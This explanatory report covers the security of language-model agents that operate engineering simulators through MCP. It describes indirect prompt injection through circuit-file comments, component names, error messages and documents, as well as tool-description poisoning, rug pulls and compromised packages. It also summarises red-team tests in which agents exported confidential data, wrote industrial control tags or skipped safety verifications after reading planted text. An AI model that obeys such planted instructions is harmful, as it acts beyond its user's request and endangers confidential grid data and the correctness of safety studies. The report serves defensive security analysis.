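# Security of language-model agents connected to engineering simulation software

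## How a language model operates a simulator through tools

Engineering simulation software takes a description of a physical system and calculates its behavior, such as the voltages along a power line, the stress in a bracket or the airflow through a turbine. Well-known examples include MATLAB and Simulink from MathWorks, the Ansys family of solvers, and OpenDSS, an open-source program for electricity distribution networks. Engineers usually run such software through a graphical interface or a script. A newer way is to run it through a language model. The engineer types a request in plain English, and the model picks the simulator functions to run and uses their output to write the answer.

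The security problems of this arrangement start in the middle of that chain. A simulation study uses files from many sources (equipment makers, contractors, customers, other departments), and the language model that reads parts of those files can also run software. The study often needs confidential data, and somebody will act on its result.

### The agent loop

By itself, a language model only generates text from text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs it in a loop in which it chooses tool calls, receives their results and chooses again. A tool is a function that the program executes when the language model calls it. Engineers also use "model" to mean the description of a circuit or a bracket. Here, "the model" means the language model, and a file that holds such a description is a "model file".

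Liu, Dong and Lian (2026) built a loop of this kind around OpenDSS at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and describe it in *Grid-Orch*. Let h₀ be the text the model starts with, which contains standing instructions from whoever built the agent, descriptions of the tools, and the engineer's request. At turn t, the model produces an action aₜ from hₜ. If aₜ is a tool call, a program executes it, appends aₜ and the result rₜ to hₜ to form hₜ₊₁, and the next turn begins. If aₜ is ordinary text, the loop stops and the engineer reads it.

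Every tool result becomes part of the input from which the model chooses its next action. Labels separate the user's words from a tool's output, but the model reads all the messages as one sequence. The model's training, rather than a rule in the program, makes it treat a tool's output as information, not instructions.

### One request through the Model Context Protocol

Without a common standard, developers have to write a separate connector for every pairing of AI application and tool. Paul, in *Releasing the MATLAB MCP Core Server on GitHub*, counts M×N connectors for M applications and N tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call external tools. Each tool needs only one connector, which works with every application that follows the standard.

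Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the same computer or elsewhere on a network. For each server, the host creates an internal connector called a client.

An engineer using Grid-Orch might ask whether there are any voltage violations on the feeder, the set of lines that carries power from a substation to customers. The model first needs a list of the available tools, so the client requests one from the server. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally specifies the parameters the tool accepts. The host gives the model this information along with the question. The description matters because it is text written by the server's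 author that the model receives before it has called any tool.

The model then calls the tool that solves the power flow, the calculation that finds the voltage at every point of a network from its loads and generators. The client passes the call to the server as a message in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The server checks the arguments against the schema, rejects the call if they do not fit, and otherwise runs OpenDSS. It returns a structured result with a success flag and explicit units. The model reads the result, calls a second tool that lists the voltage at every bus (a connection point in the network), and compares the voltages with the acceptable range. In one example that Liu and colleagues give, the reply singled out the bus "rg60" at 1.056 times its nominal voltage. The solver computed that number, but the name "rg60" came from the circuit file and passed unchanged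 through the solver and the server into the text the model reads.

Errors from failed calls reach the model by the same path. Grid-Orch adds a hint to each error, for instance that the circuit must be loaded first, so that the model can correct itself without the engineer's help. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients in general pass execution errors to the model so that it can retry with better parameters. This recovery works only if the model acts on advice in a tool's output, and a model that ignored all such advice would be safer but much less useful.

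Tools are one of three things a server can offer, along with resources and prompts. Resources are data the host can fetch, and Grid-Orch publishes the active circuit files as resources. Prompts are prepared templates, and Grid-Orch has one that gives every session the field's notation and the standard voltage limits. Unlike resources and prompts, tools are designed in the protocol for the model to discover and invoke on its own. Under the specification, a human should always be able to deny a call, but the application's developers decide how that interaction works.

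Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes two standard ways for a client and server to exchange messages, stdio and Streamable HTTP. With stdio, the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same computer and exchanges one message per line with it. A subprocess normally runs under the account of the person who started the host, so a local server can open whatever that person can open unless something restricts it. According to MathWorks, once an engineer has configured the MATLAB server, starting the Claude Desktop chat program also starts a copy of MATLAB. With Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message as a web request to a server that may belong to another organisation, and the arguments of each call leave the engineer's computer.

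A simulation also has to persist between calls, because an engineer loads a circuit once and then changes and solves it many times. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the July 2026 revision of the protocol is stateless. Under this revision, a server that keeps a circuit open gives the model an identifier, and the model sends it back with each later call.

Under MCP, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host is responsible for enforcing this. But the host also combines the servers' outputs into one context for the model, so text from a file-reading server can affect the calls the model makes to a simulation server, even though the two servers never exchange messages.

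### Simulators with MCP servers

Grid-Orch is the most fully described of the systems that connect a simulator in this way. It has four layers. The top layer is a web page with a chat panel, charts and a map of the feeder. The second runs the agent loop and can use either a cloud model (Gemini or Claude) or one that runs on the utility's own machines. The third is the MCP server, and the fourth is OpenDSS itself. The server offers 36 tools in eleven categories, including loading circuits, solving them, reading voltages, running simulations over a day, adding capacitor banks, moving the taps of voltage regulators and exporting results. Each tool is typed, meaning it performs one fixed operation and accepts only parameters of stated types and ranges. Liu and colleagues call the boundary between model and solver a "capability firewall" because the model never runs its own code. The server also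 rejects file paths outside an approved directory.

Liu and colleagues tested the agent's function and speed. On a standard test feeder with 123 buses, the agent found all 28 buses whose voltage was too low, and its values were identical to those from a direct OpenDSS script. A system-wide voltage check took 4.2 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the cloud and 8.3 seconds with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on local hardware, which keeps the data inside the utility. The tests used a real simulator, but the circuits were public test circuits and no user tried to mislead the agent. Liu and colleagues warn that a model may pick a related but wrong tool or infer a parameter that the user never gave, and they ask that an engineer review a study before anyone relies on it.

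The French transmission operator RTE has moved a step closer to operational use. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) presents pypowsybl-mcp, an open-source server for the grid simulator that RTE uses internally. The server has 34 tools in seven groups, including 16 for inspecting and changing network elements. One group loads networks from files or web addresses, and one tool exports the study as a Python script so that an engineer can audit it. The results of a large study are too long for a model to read at once, so the server filters out limit checks that raise no concern and aggregates the rest, with details available on request. Whether the model notices a problem therefore depends partly on the server's filtering rules. In RTE's preliminary tests on standard benchmarks and real-size grids, the agent completed a study of what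 happens when a single network element fails. A quantitative evaluation is still only planned, as is role-based access, which would hide the tools that planners use to alter the grid's structure from the people who operate it.

PowerMCP is an open-source collection of servers for power-system software, and was at version 0.1.0 in June 2026. The basic installation covers two open-source programs, pandapower and PyPSA. Optional installations add OpenDSS and commercial programs such as PSS/E, PowerFactory, PSCAD and PowerWorld. The installer records where the commercial software is on the computer and writes the configuration for three AI applications. Each server then runs locally over stdio. An engineer can use two commands to set up an agent that operates a licensed planning tool on the same workstation that holds the company's network data.

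In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, Etingov and Biswas (2026) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory connected agents to PSS/E, Siemens' transmission-planning program, through a custom MCP server. They built one version on OpenAI's agent toolkit and one on Anthropic's Claude Code, and both completed representative studies on public datasets. Both versions could also run commands and Python on the local machine. A restriction like Grid-Orch's would offer little protection there, because an agent with a command line can bypass the typed tools.

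Vendors have since released their own tools. MathWorks released its MATLAB server on 31 October 2025 with five tools, including one that runs any MATLAB code the model sends. By autumn 2026 the server had reached version 0.13.0. MathWorks' *Agentic AI for MATLAB and Simulink* also lists toolkits for Simulink and for its code-checking product Polyspace, and a separate framework that offers selected MATLAB functions as tools to many users from a central server. The Simulink toolkit builds on the MATLAB server.

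The Ansys package list includes MCP servers for Electronics Desktop, Fluent, Mechanical, MAPDL, CFX and Lumerical, a shared base for them, and a package that serves as a common hub. The servers differ in how much freedom they give the model. The *PyMAPDL MCP Server*, for the structural solver MAPDL, can run solver commands and arbitrary Python in a session that persists between requests, while the CFX server validates snippets before running them. In their last numbered releases, most of these packages were well below version 1.0 (the MAPDL server was at 0.2.1 in June 2026), so an assessment of any of them will soon be out of date.

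### The interconnection study

In a hypothetical case, a solar developer wants to connect a plant to a utility's distribution feeder. The developer sends the utility a circuit file describing the plant, and an engineer at the utility asks an agent to check whether the feeder's voltages would stay within limits.

The invented case resembles a test that Liu and colleagues ran with Grid-Orch. Given a single question in plain English, Grid-Orch assessed a 2-megawatt solar plant at one bus of a 13-bus test feeder in under two minutes, while they estimated that the manual procedure takes several hours. The test checked only steady-state voltage, whereas a full interconnection review also covers fault currents and protection settings. Unlike the test, the invented case involves a circuit file from an outside party and a confidential feeder model.

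The agent runs in a desktop application on the engineer's workstation and communicates with a simulation server over stdio. The language model runs at a cloud provider. The agent loads the developer's file, adds it to the feeder model, solves the power flow, checks every bus voltage and writes a report. The acceptable voltage range is 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, meaning 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal voltage, or about 11.85 to 13.09 kilovolts on a 12.47-kilovolt feeder.

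| Tool | What the model reads afterwards | Who can have written those words |
|---|---|---|
| Open the developer's circuit file | Element names, parameters, comments | The developer, its consultants, makers of the equipment it describes |
| Load the utility's feeder model | Summary of buses, lines, loads and settings | The utility's planners and past contractors |
| Add the plant to the feeder | Confirmation, warnings, errors | The server's author and the solver's programmers, with names from both files inserted |
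| Solve the power flow | Whether the calculation converged, log lines | The same people, again with inserted names |
| List bus voltages | Bus names and per-unit values | The developer and the utility for the names; the solver supplies the numbers |
| Write the report | Confirmation and file location | The server's author |

The model also reads the tool descriptions, which the server's author wrote. The engineer, whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow, wrote one short request. Most of the text the model reads in this study comes from other people, and at least one of them, the developer, has a financial interest in the answer.

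The agent needs the developer's file and the feeder model, which contains the network's layout, customers' loads and equipment settings. This is operational data, meaning non-public information about real plant or networks, including the simulation models that engineers build from it. The agent may be able to read much more, because the server runs under the engineer's account. Limits set by the server's author or the utility, such as Grid-Orch's approved directory, determine whether the agent can read data on other feeders, stored passwords or unrelated correspondence.

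### Trust boundaries and what is at stake

A trust boundary is a line that data or control crosses when it passes between parties that have different rights or are trusted to different degrees. The clearest one in the study lies between the developer and the utility. The circuit file crosses it when the utility receives the file, and the finished report may cross back when the utility answers the application.

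A less visible boundary lies inside the agent, between the engineer's instructions, which the agent should obey, and tool output, which it should only take into account. Both are in the same model context, and no component of the basic loop enforces the difference. Model Context Protocol requires servers to sanitize their outputs, but only in general terms, so each server's developer has to decide what sanitizing means for a bus name or a solver warning.

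The next boundary is between the model and the server, where generated text becomes an action with the rights of the engineer's account. With Grid-Orch's tools, the server can refuse anything that does not match a schema, but a server that accepts Python has much less to check against. The last boundary is the edge of the utility's own network. In the study, data crosses it at every turn of the loop, because the host sends the accumulated conversation, including feeder data, to the cloud provider that runs the model. Liu and colleagues offer a local model to avoid this, but running the model locally does not protect the boundary inside the agent.

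An attacker could damage or take three assets. The first is the workstation, which is valuable in itself and for the access it gives to other systems. The second is the feeder model and its related data, which are confidential and would show an attacker how a real network is built and where it is weak. The third is the correctness of the result, which ordinary computer security tends to leave out. If the report lists a bus voltage of 1.04 per unit when the solver found 1.07, the utility may approve a plant that pushes its customers' voltage over the limit, even though nobody has stolen a file or broken into a machine.

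### Why a fixed script does not share the weakness

The utility could run the same study with a conventional script that loads and joins the two files, calls the same solver, compares each voltage with 0.95 and 1.05, and fills in a report template. The script would read the same file from the same developer, but its parser would skip any comment addressed to the software opening the file. If the same text were in a bus name, the script would copy it into a table cell, where it might confuse a reader.

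In the script, the programmer wrote every possible step beforehand, and the input can affect their order only through conditions the programmer chose, such as a voltage above 1.05. The agent's next step is instead a function of hₜ, the whole accumulated text, only some of which the developer wrote. Words in the circuit file can therefore, in principle, cause a tool call that the engineer never asked for. This is usually called prompt injection, in which the language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user.

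A script that calls a solver is also vulnerable to hostile files. False line data produces false voltages whichever program calls the solver. A file can also exploit a flaw in the software that parses it. Engineers write OpenDSS circuits as scripts, so a circuit file can contain commands as well as data. An agent has all of these problems and one more.

Picault and Goubet give the practical reason for using an agent instead of a script. In a real grid study, the hypotheses change as preliminary results come in and analysts go back and forth between tools, so nobody can write down the steps beforehand. An agent is useful there because its next step depends on what it has just read, but this also leaves it open to injection.

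For some tasks, Grid-Orch uses "skills", which are fixed Python procedures that call the simulator's tools in an order their programmer chose. One skill, for example, looks for the best place to put capacitors. Liu and colleagues introduced skills to stop a model from skipping or reordering steps in a safety-relevant analysis, not to defend against attack. But skills also give an attacker less opportunity, because text in an intermediate result cannot redirect a skill that is already running. The model still decides which skill to start and with what parameters, and it reads the result before choosing again.

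## Instructions hidden in model files, logs and results

### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

The model receives the labels around a tool result as tokens (words or fragments of words), in the same sequence as the circuit file between them. It gives less weight to instructions between the labels only because it was trained on examples to do so, and other text can override this tendency.

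A parser recognizes a comment in a circuit file by the character that opens it, so no wording inside the comment can turn it into a command. Whether a language model treats a passage as an instruction, however, depends partly on the wording. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, writes that models trust any text that sounds convincing. He adds that MCP did not create the problem, which exists wherever a model with tools reads text from untrusted sources.

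Training the model to ignore all text in a file that resembles an instruction would not work, because engineers want the model to act on some of that text. For example, the developer's file may contain a comment that the plant never exports more than 1.8 megawatts, and the agent should simulate it that way. The file may also contain a comment that the utility has waived the voltage check at the plant's bus. The two comments have the same grammatical form, so the model has to infer from context that the developer has the authority to describe its own plant but not to waive the utility's checks.

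Model developers therefore train models to resist malicious instructions, and accept that this resistance will be incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against an automated attacker so that it learns to resist such instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. This training makes attacks fail more often but does not guarantee that the model will resist every attack.

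*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker supplies the instructions as a user of the model, from indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in outside content such as a web page, a document or a tool's response. A hostile circuit file is an example of the indirect form.

### One injection through the interconnection study

Suppose the developer's file contains a comment, next to the inverter's definition, that describes a copy of the feeder summary as a required attachment to the application. The solver skips the comment. The model's first action, a₀, opens the file, and the server returns the plant's elements, their parameters and the comments. The host appends this result to the context, which becomes h₁. The model then loads the utility's feeder model, so h₂ contains both the comment and a summary of the confidential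 network.

The model chooses its next call based on h₂. With an ordinary file, it would most likely add the plant to the feeder. The comment makes it more likely that the model will instead call the data export tool, with a shared folder as the destination. The engineer never asked for an export, but the server runs such a call with the rights of the engineer's account because the tool exists, the parameters have the right types and the folder is inside the approved directory. The basic loop doesn't compare the call with the original request.

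The export tool reports success, and the model then solves the power flow and writes an accurate report. An engineer who reads only the report has no reason to suspect anything. Even if the model had not followed the comment at this turn, the comment would remain in the context at every later turn.

An extra call is the easiest effect to spot afterwards because it appears in the log. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight*, an injected instruction can also change a call's arguments or how the model interprets earlier results. In the study, the agent might add the plant at half its real size, or treat a voltage of 1.07 per unit as covered by an exemption. In either case, the log would show the expected sequence of calls.

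Typed tools do not stop an agent from acting on hidden instructions. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the example of a tampered work order that leads an agent to open a heavily loaded line. The command satisfies the tool's schema, but it may cut off part of the network or overload another line.

### Where simulators carry free text

Comments give an attacker the most room for hidden instructions, but they are also the easiest channel to block. A server that parses the circuit and returns only its elements leaves comments out, while a general file-reading tool, or a code-running tool that prints the file, passes them all to the agent. Block annotations, the notes that engineers place on a Simulink diagram, are harder to leave out because they often explain why the diagram looks as it does, and an agent asked to explain or modify the diagram needs that information.

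Component names travel further because the solver uses them, as with the bus name "rg60" in Grid-Orch's reply. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes a similar case in structural simulation, where an agent redesigns a stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open. After each round, the agent receives tables of strain for every ring and link, named as in the design files, so it can trace a strain peak to the feature that can change it. Replacing the names with neutral numbers would close this channel, but the server would have to keep a mapping back to the design. A name leaves an attacker much less room for instructions than a comment does, though.

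Material libraries spread text from one project to another. An entry for a steel or a polymer lists properties such as density and stiffness, usually with a name, a description and a note on the data's source. Teams reuse these entries for years, so a malicious instruction hidden in a description can reach studies that have no connection with the person who wrote it.

Error messages and logs deserve particular attention because a solver that rejects an element commonly quotes the element's name, which puts text from the file inside a message from trusted software. An attacker can also imitate one of Grid-Orch's correction hints, which the designers intended the agent to follow.

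Agents also look up information in documents. Rafy lists equipment descriptions, vendor documents, tickets and alarm annotations as untrusted channels in a control room, and a planning engineer's agent would read many of the same documents. Manuals are a difficult case because people write them to be followed. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tests this with 500 README files, the installation and usage notes that accompany software. It inserts instructions in the file itself, on a linked page, or on a page linked from that one, and varies the wording from open commands to apparent defaults.

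The last channel is the plots that the stent agent draws and then views, since their legends or axis labels can contain names from the design files. A filter that searches text results would not detect words inside an image. The survey *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) cites work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues on injecting instructions through manipulated images and sounds, though that work did not involve engineering plots.

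### The WinCC demonstration

*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, published in July 2025 by the pseudonymous author veganmosfet, showed the whole path from a document to an industrial command. The target was WinCC, Siemens' software for supervising and controlling industrial plants. WinCC represents each measurement or switch as a tag, a named value that a program can read and, where permitted, write. Veganmosfet installed an open-source MCP server that connects an AI application to WinCC V8 and lets the model read and write tags. The server communicated with a simple mock-up that veganmosfet built in place of a real WinCC system. The host was Claude Desktop and the model was Claude Sonnet 4.

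The attack began outside the control software, with an emailed PDF that looked like an ordinary request for a salary review. The PDF also contained small white text on a white background, which a person would not see but the model received as part of the text. The last hidden sentence was in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. It decoded to an instruction to switch on a pump by writing to the pump's tag.

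The user asked only for a summary. Claude summarized the visible letter but also called the tool that writes tags. The call ran without confirmation because the user had earlier chosen to always accept such requests, a choice the author attributes to fatigue with repeated dialogs. In the accompanying story, the pump then damages several machines, but this part is fiction.

The server, the desktop application and the model were real, so the demonstration shows that text in an unrelated document could produce a valid write command to a connected industrial tool. The mock-up could not show whether a working WinCC installation would have accepted the command, or whether the plant's own interlocks would have blocked the pump. The author gives no success rate, and Sonnet 4 is now several generations old.

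veganmosfet found no bug in the server and blames the way agents mix untrusted content with instructions. The advice is to make such connections read-only by default, to require confirmation of every action, and to treat emails, PDFs and logs as hostile. For an engineer with a simulation server connected to the same desktop application, the unsettling detail is that the task had nothing to do with the plant. Any attachment the engineer asks the agent to summarize can reach the simulator's tools.

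### The test on a power simulator

No one appears to have published an injection test on agents that operate fluid, structural or CAD software. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) comes closest to testing the interconnection study. Xia used OpenDSS to simulate a standard feeder with 123 buses and 26 solar plants. In each case, the agent had to approve, trim, reject or escalate a request to let some of the plants export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. The agent's seven tools included an estimate of the feeder's present state, a prediction of the voltages after the change, and readings from customers' smart meters.

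Xia then falsified the data reported by the solar plants, so that unsafe requests looked safe in both the estimate and the prediction. The smart meter readings were still accurate. With no injected text, three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) usually compared the estimate with the meter readings without being asked. Across 174 runs on unsafe requests, none of their decisions pushed the voltage over the limit.

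For the injection test, Xia added a note in which the aggregator, a company that manages many small plants, stated that verification was not required. Each model received 29 unsafe requests with the note present. Opus approved none, and Haiku approved two without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the plants making the request rather than where the predicted voltage rise was largest.

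These counts do not establish Xia's conclusion that one sentence in a data field switched the check off for two of the three models. Chance could easily produce two failures against none, and Sonnet did check, though in the wrong places. The results also do not show that Opus is immune, since zero failures in 29 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of roughly one in ten. The note was a single fixed sentence that had not been tuned to the models, so a determined attacker might do better. The study covered only one feeder and one family of models, and it used tools that Xia designed.

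Following the note meant skipping a check. This involves no suspicious tool call, so a monitor that looks for unrequested actions would find nothing. Skipping the check did harm only because the telemetry was also false. In the interconnection study, the developer writes both the plant's parameters and the comments beside them, so it could supply both false data and an instruction to skip the check.

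In a power-systems study, Rafy tested a safety check by using a random generator in place of a compromised language-model agent. The generator was set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time, and Rafy reports that 84.2% of the grid actions proposed under attack were unsafe. Rafy states that this figure does not measure susceptibility to injection.

### False errors and poisoned data in MCP tests

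Larger samples are available only for general-purpose agents. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran about 2,000 attacks against ten models, using real tools connected through MCP. The 65 user tasks came from areas such as travel, academic search and IT development. The attacker's aims included ending a running process and altering stored data. Zhang and colleagues inspected the agent's workspace after each run to see whether the attack had worked. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, averaged 40.35% over twelve kinds of attack.

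Three of the twelve directly involve tool results. In a false-error attack, the tool returns a made-up error claiming that the model must carry out some instruction before it can get the result. In user impersonation, the tool's response is written to look like a new message from the user. Both require a malicious tool. In retrieval injection, a trustworthy tool fetches data that an attacker has poisoned, as when a utility opens a hostile circuit file with a trustworthy server.

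| Model | False error | User impersonation | Retrieval injection | User tasks completed under attack (all attack types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.02% | 35.08% | 0% | 34.10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.02% | 7.54% | 0% | 32.14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.92% | 91.80% | 40% | 71.96% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 65.90% | 46.89% | 40% | 73.92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.25% | 65.57% | 75% | 86.37% |
| GPT-5 | 1.31% | 0.33% | 30% | 84.33% |
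| Average of all ten models | 39.21% | 45.69% | 20% | 56.50% |

The first two rows are the models that Liu and colleagues timed on Grid-Orch. No retrieval injection succeeded against either, but each completed only about a third of the users' tasks, so some attacks may have failed because the model could not make the necessary calls. Every retrieval figure in the full results is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each model was tested on only about 20 such cases. GPT-5 almost never followed a false error or an impersonated user, but it followed instructions in retrieved data in 30% of cases.

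A simulation server that an attacker does not control could still deliver something like a false error. A malicious developer could give a component a name that reads like the end of an error message. If the solver quoted that name when it rejected the component, the model would receive the attacker's words inside a real error. Zhang and colleagues did not test this attack. Their false errors came from tools the attacker controlled, so the 39% average is not an estimate for it.

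They also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. Their results only partly support this. GPT-5 completed more tasks than GPT-4o-mini, yet fewer attacks succeeded against it overall (37.17% compared with 58.56%), and the smaller of two Qwen3 models was more vulnerable than the larger. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and later models contradict this conclusion more clearly.

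### Success rates for models of 2026

Most of the recent comparisons come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Its benchmark draws on a public contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the contest's 41-scenario format: 18 scenarios for agents that use tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen. Each scenario sets a harmless user task, one place where the attacker may insert text, and the harmful action that counts as success. The contestant knows that action and sees the conversation up to where the text is inserted, which is more than a solar developer would normally know about a utility's agent.

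The benchmark reports the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the results for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). OpenAI published its own results for GPT-6 Astra in September.

| Model | Results published by | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
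| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results, so the two companies' tests must have used different attacks or settings. Astra's 8.5% is therefore comparable with OpenAI's 27.0% for Sol, but not with Opus 5's 2.0%. On OpenAI's own automated attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.

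These rates depend heavily on the attacker. In the benchmark, which uses a collection of existing attacks, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. When Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, adapted its text to the model in a coding environment, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Shade's results are also hard to compare across developers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that Shade trained against Claude models, and that replaying a recorded session on a different model can produce unexpected behavior. It also explains that every insertion point in the test had to accept text of any length, as a comment in a circuit file does but a bus name does not.

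The kind of software the agent operates matters at least as much. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases (57.1% with safeguards). An agent that sends typed calls to OpenDSS may therefore face quite different risks from one that clicks through a solver's windows, even if both use the same model.

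Progress since then has been fast. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. A utility that runs a small local model to keep its feeder data inside the company does not have that software or the benefit of Opus 5's training. None of these tests included an engineering simulator.

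### What repeated exposure adds up to

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of at least one successful attack over a year's work. If each hostile file succeeds with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of n files succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per file, the chance passes 50% at the 69th file and reaches about 87% at 200 files. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* cites 1% as a measured result against an adaptive attacker and describes it as a meaningful risk. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, the chance over 200 hostile files is about 33%.

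The 87% figure assumes that all 200 files contain an attack, so it describes a utility under sustained attack rather than a typical year. Most files a utility receives are presumably harmless. If only one file in a hundred is hostile, the average chance per file falls to 0.01%, and the chance over 200 files falls to about 2%. Nobody has published a count of hostile simulation files.

Test data also contradict the assumption that repeated attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that older model of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would produce about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The difference probably arises because the 4.7% is an average across combinations of task and attack, some of which succeed easily and others hardly ever,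 so repeating an attempt in a resistant case adds little.

A utility's files would resemble one another. Suppose 200 of them come from developers who used the same consultant's template, and each contains the same hostile comment. The language model might follow that comment almost every time or almost never. If the average rate is 1%, the expected number of compromised studies is two, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, the utility will probably have one or a few compromised studies. With a shared template, it will most likely have none, but there is a small chance that nearly all 200 will be compromised.

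By contrast, the probability p rises from one attempt to the next if the attacker learns. A developer whose application comes back with questions can revise the file and resubmit it, and the utility's reply may reveal how the agent read the first version. Anyone with access to the same language model can also rehearse the attack privately, as often as they like, before sending the utility a file.

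## Tool servers that are malicious or change after approval

A malicious tool server can affect an agent before any tool runs, because the host collects the server's tool descriptions when it connects and gives them to the model. A hostile circuit file can affect the agent only after a tool has read it.

### How an unused tool changes a simulation

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description. Suppose the engineer in the interconnection study has also installed a community server with a tool that converts units. The tool's description explains the conversion, but it also contains an instruction to enter half a plant's rating when using a different tool to add the plant to a feeder, supposedly because of how the simulator counts phases.

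The engineer asks for the voltage check without mentioning units. The model reads the rule in the unit converter's description alongside the legitimate simulation server's tool descriptions, then calls the simulation server's tool to add the plant and enters half the real rating. The tool accepts the number because it has the right type and falls within the permitted range. The unit converter never runs, so its call log stays empty.

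MCP does not check the wording of tool descriptions. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that the parameter descriptions in a tool's schema have the same weakness, because they are also free text that the model reads.

A malicious server can also attack the client program during connection, without involving the model. Shen and colleagues cite a flaw in mcp-remote, a package that links local hosts to remote servers. A server could run commands on the user's computer by sending a crafted web address during login. Client developers can fix such a flaw with an update, but tool poisoning uses the protocol as designed.

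### Later changes, borrowed names and compromised packages

Someone who reads a tool's full description before installing the server can catch one that is poisoned from the start. A server can evade that review by showing a harmless description first and a different one after approval, which is often called a "rug pull". The operator of a remote server can change the description at any time. A local server changes through a new release, which may be fetched automatically if the start-up command names a package without a version.

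Beurer-Kellner and Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs combined the two attacks in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). They connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp server and to a malicious server whose only tool offered a fact of the day. After the user approved that tool, the malicious server replaced its description with one containing instructions for the model to use the WhatsApp server differently. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent sent the user's chat history to the attacker's number through the WhatsApp server. The confirmation dialog contained the stolen text, but the user had to scroll sideways to see it. The demonstration does not show how often the attack would succeed.

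In a name collision, a malicious server offers a tool with the same name as a legitimate one, such as a second tool for solving the power flow. The host may reject the duplicate, keep both tools or silently drop one. If the host keeps the attacker's version, the call and its arguments go to the attacker's server. Server and package names can also collide, or differ by one letter that an engineer overlooks.

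An attacker can compromise a package by putting malicious code into a new release of a legitimate server or into a library the server depends on. The tool descriptions stay the same, and the code runs under the engineer's account as soon as the host starts the server. Because the attacker doesn't need to deceive the model, even a model that resists every prompt injection gives no protection.

### Tests of poisoned descriptions

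Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the *MCPTox* test on 45 working MCP servers with 353 tools. In each case, they added one poisoned tool description to a legitimate server's tool list, gave the model a harmless request and recorded the tool call it wrote. They counted the attack as a success if the model used a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose, and as a failure if it called the poisoned tool itself, because such a call is easier to notice. The abstract gives 1,348 cases, but the breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

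The attack success rate averaged 36.5% over 20 model settings, with a maximum of 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed a parameter in a call the user wanted, as in the unit-converter example, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks meant to make the model call a different tool succeeded in 36.7% of cases when the user had asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function, and in 26.7% when the user had asked for something else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate of outright refusal, at less than 3%.

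The test included both models that Liu and colleagues timed on Grid-Orch. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 59.7% and Llama 3.1 8B had 14.1%. Llama's lower rate may again reflect limited ability rather than better judgement. When Wang and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size, its rate rose from 14.0% to 41.8%.

They also placed injections written for tool results in tool descriptions. Almost none worked, with a success rate of 0.1% against Qwen3 8B with reasoning. They suggest that the injections failed because the text lacked a condition tying the instruction to something the user might request. Whatever the reason, a model's score on hostile files is a poor predictor of how it will handle hostile descriptions.

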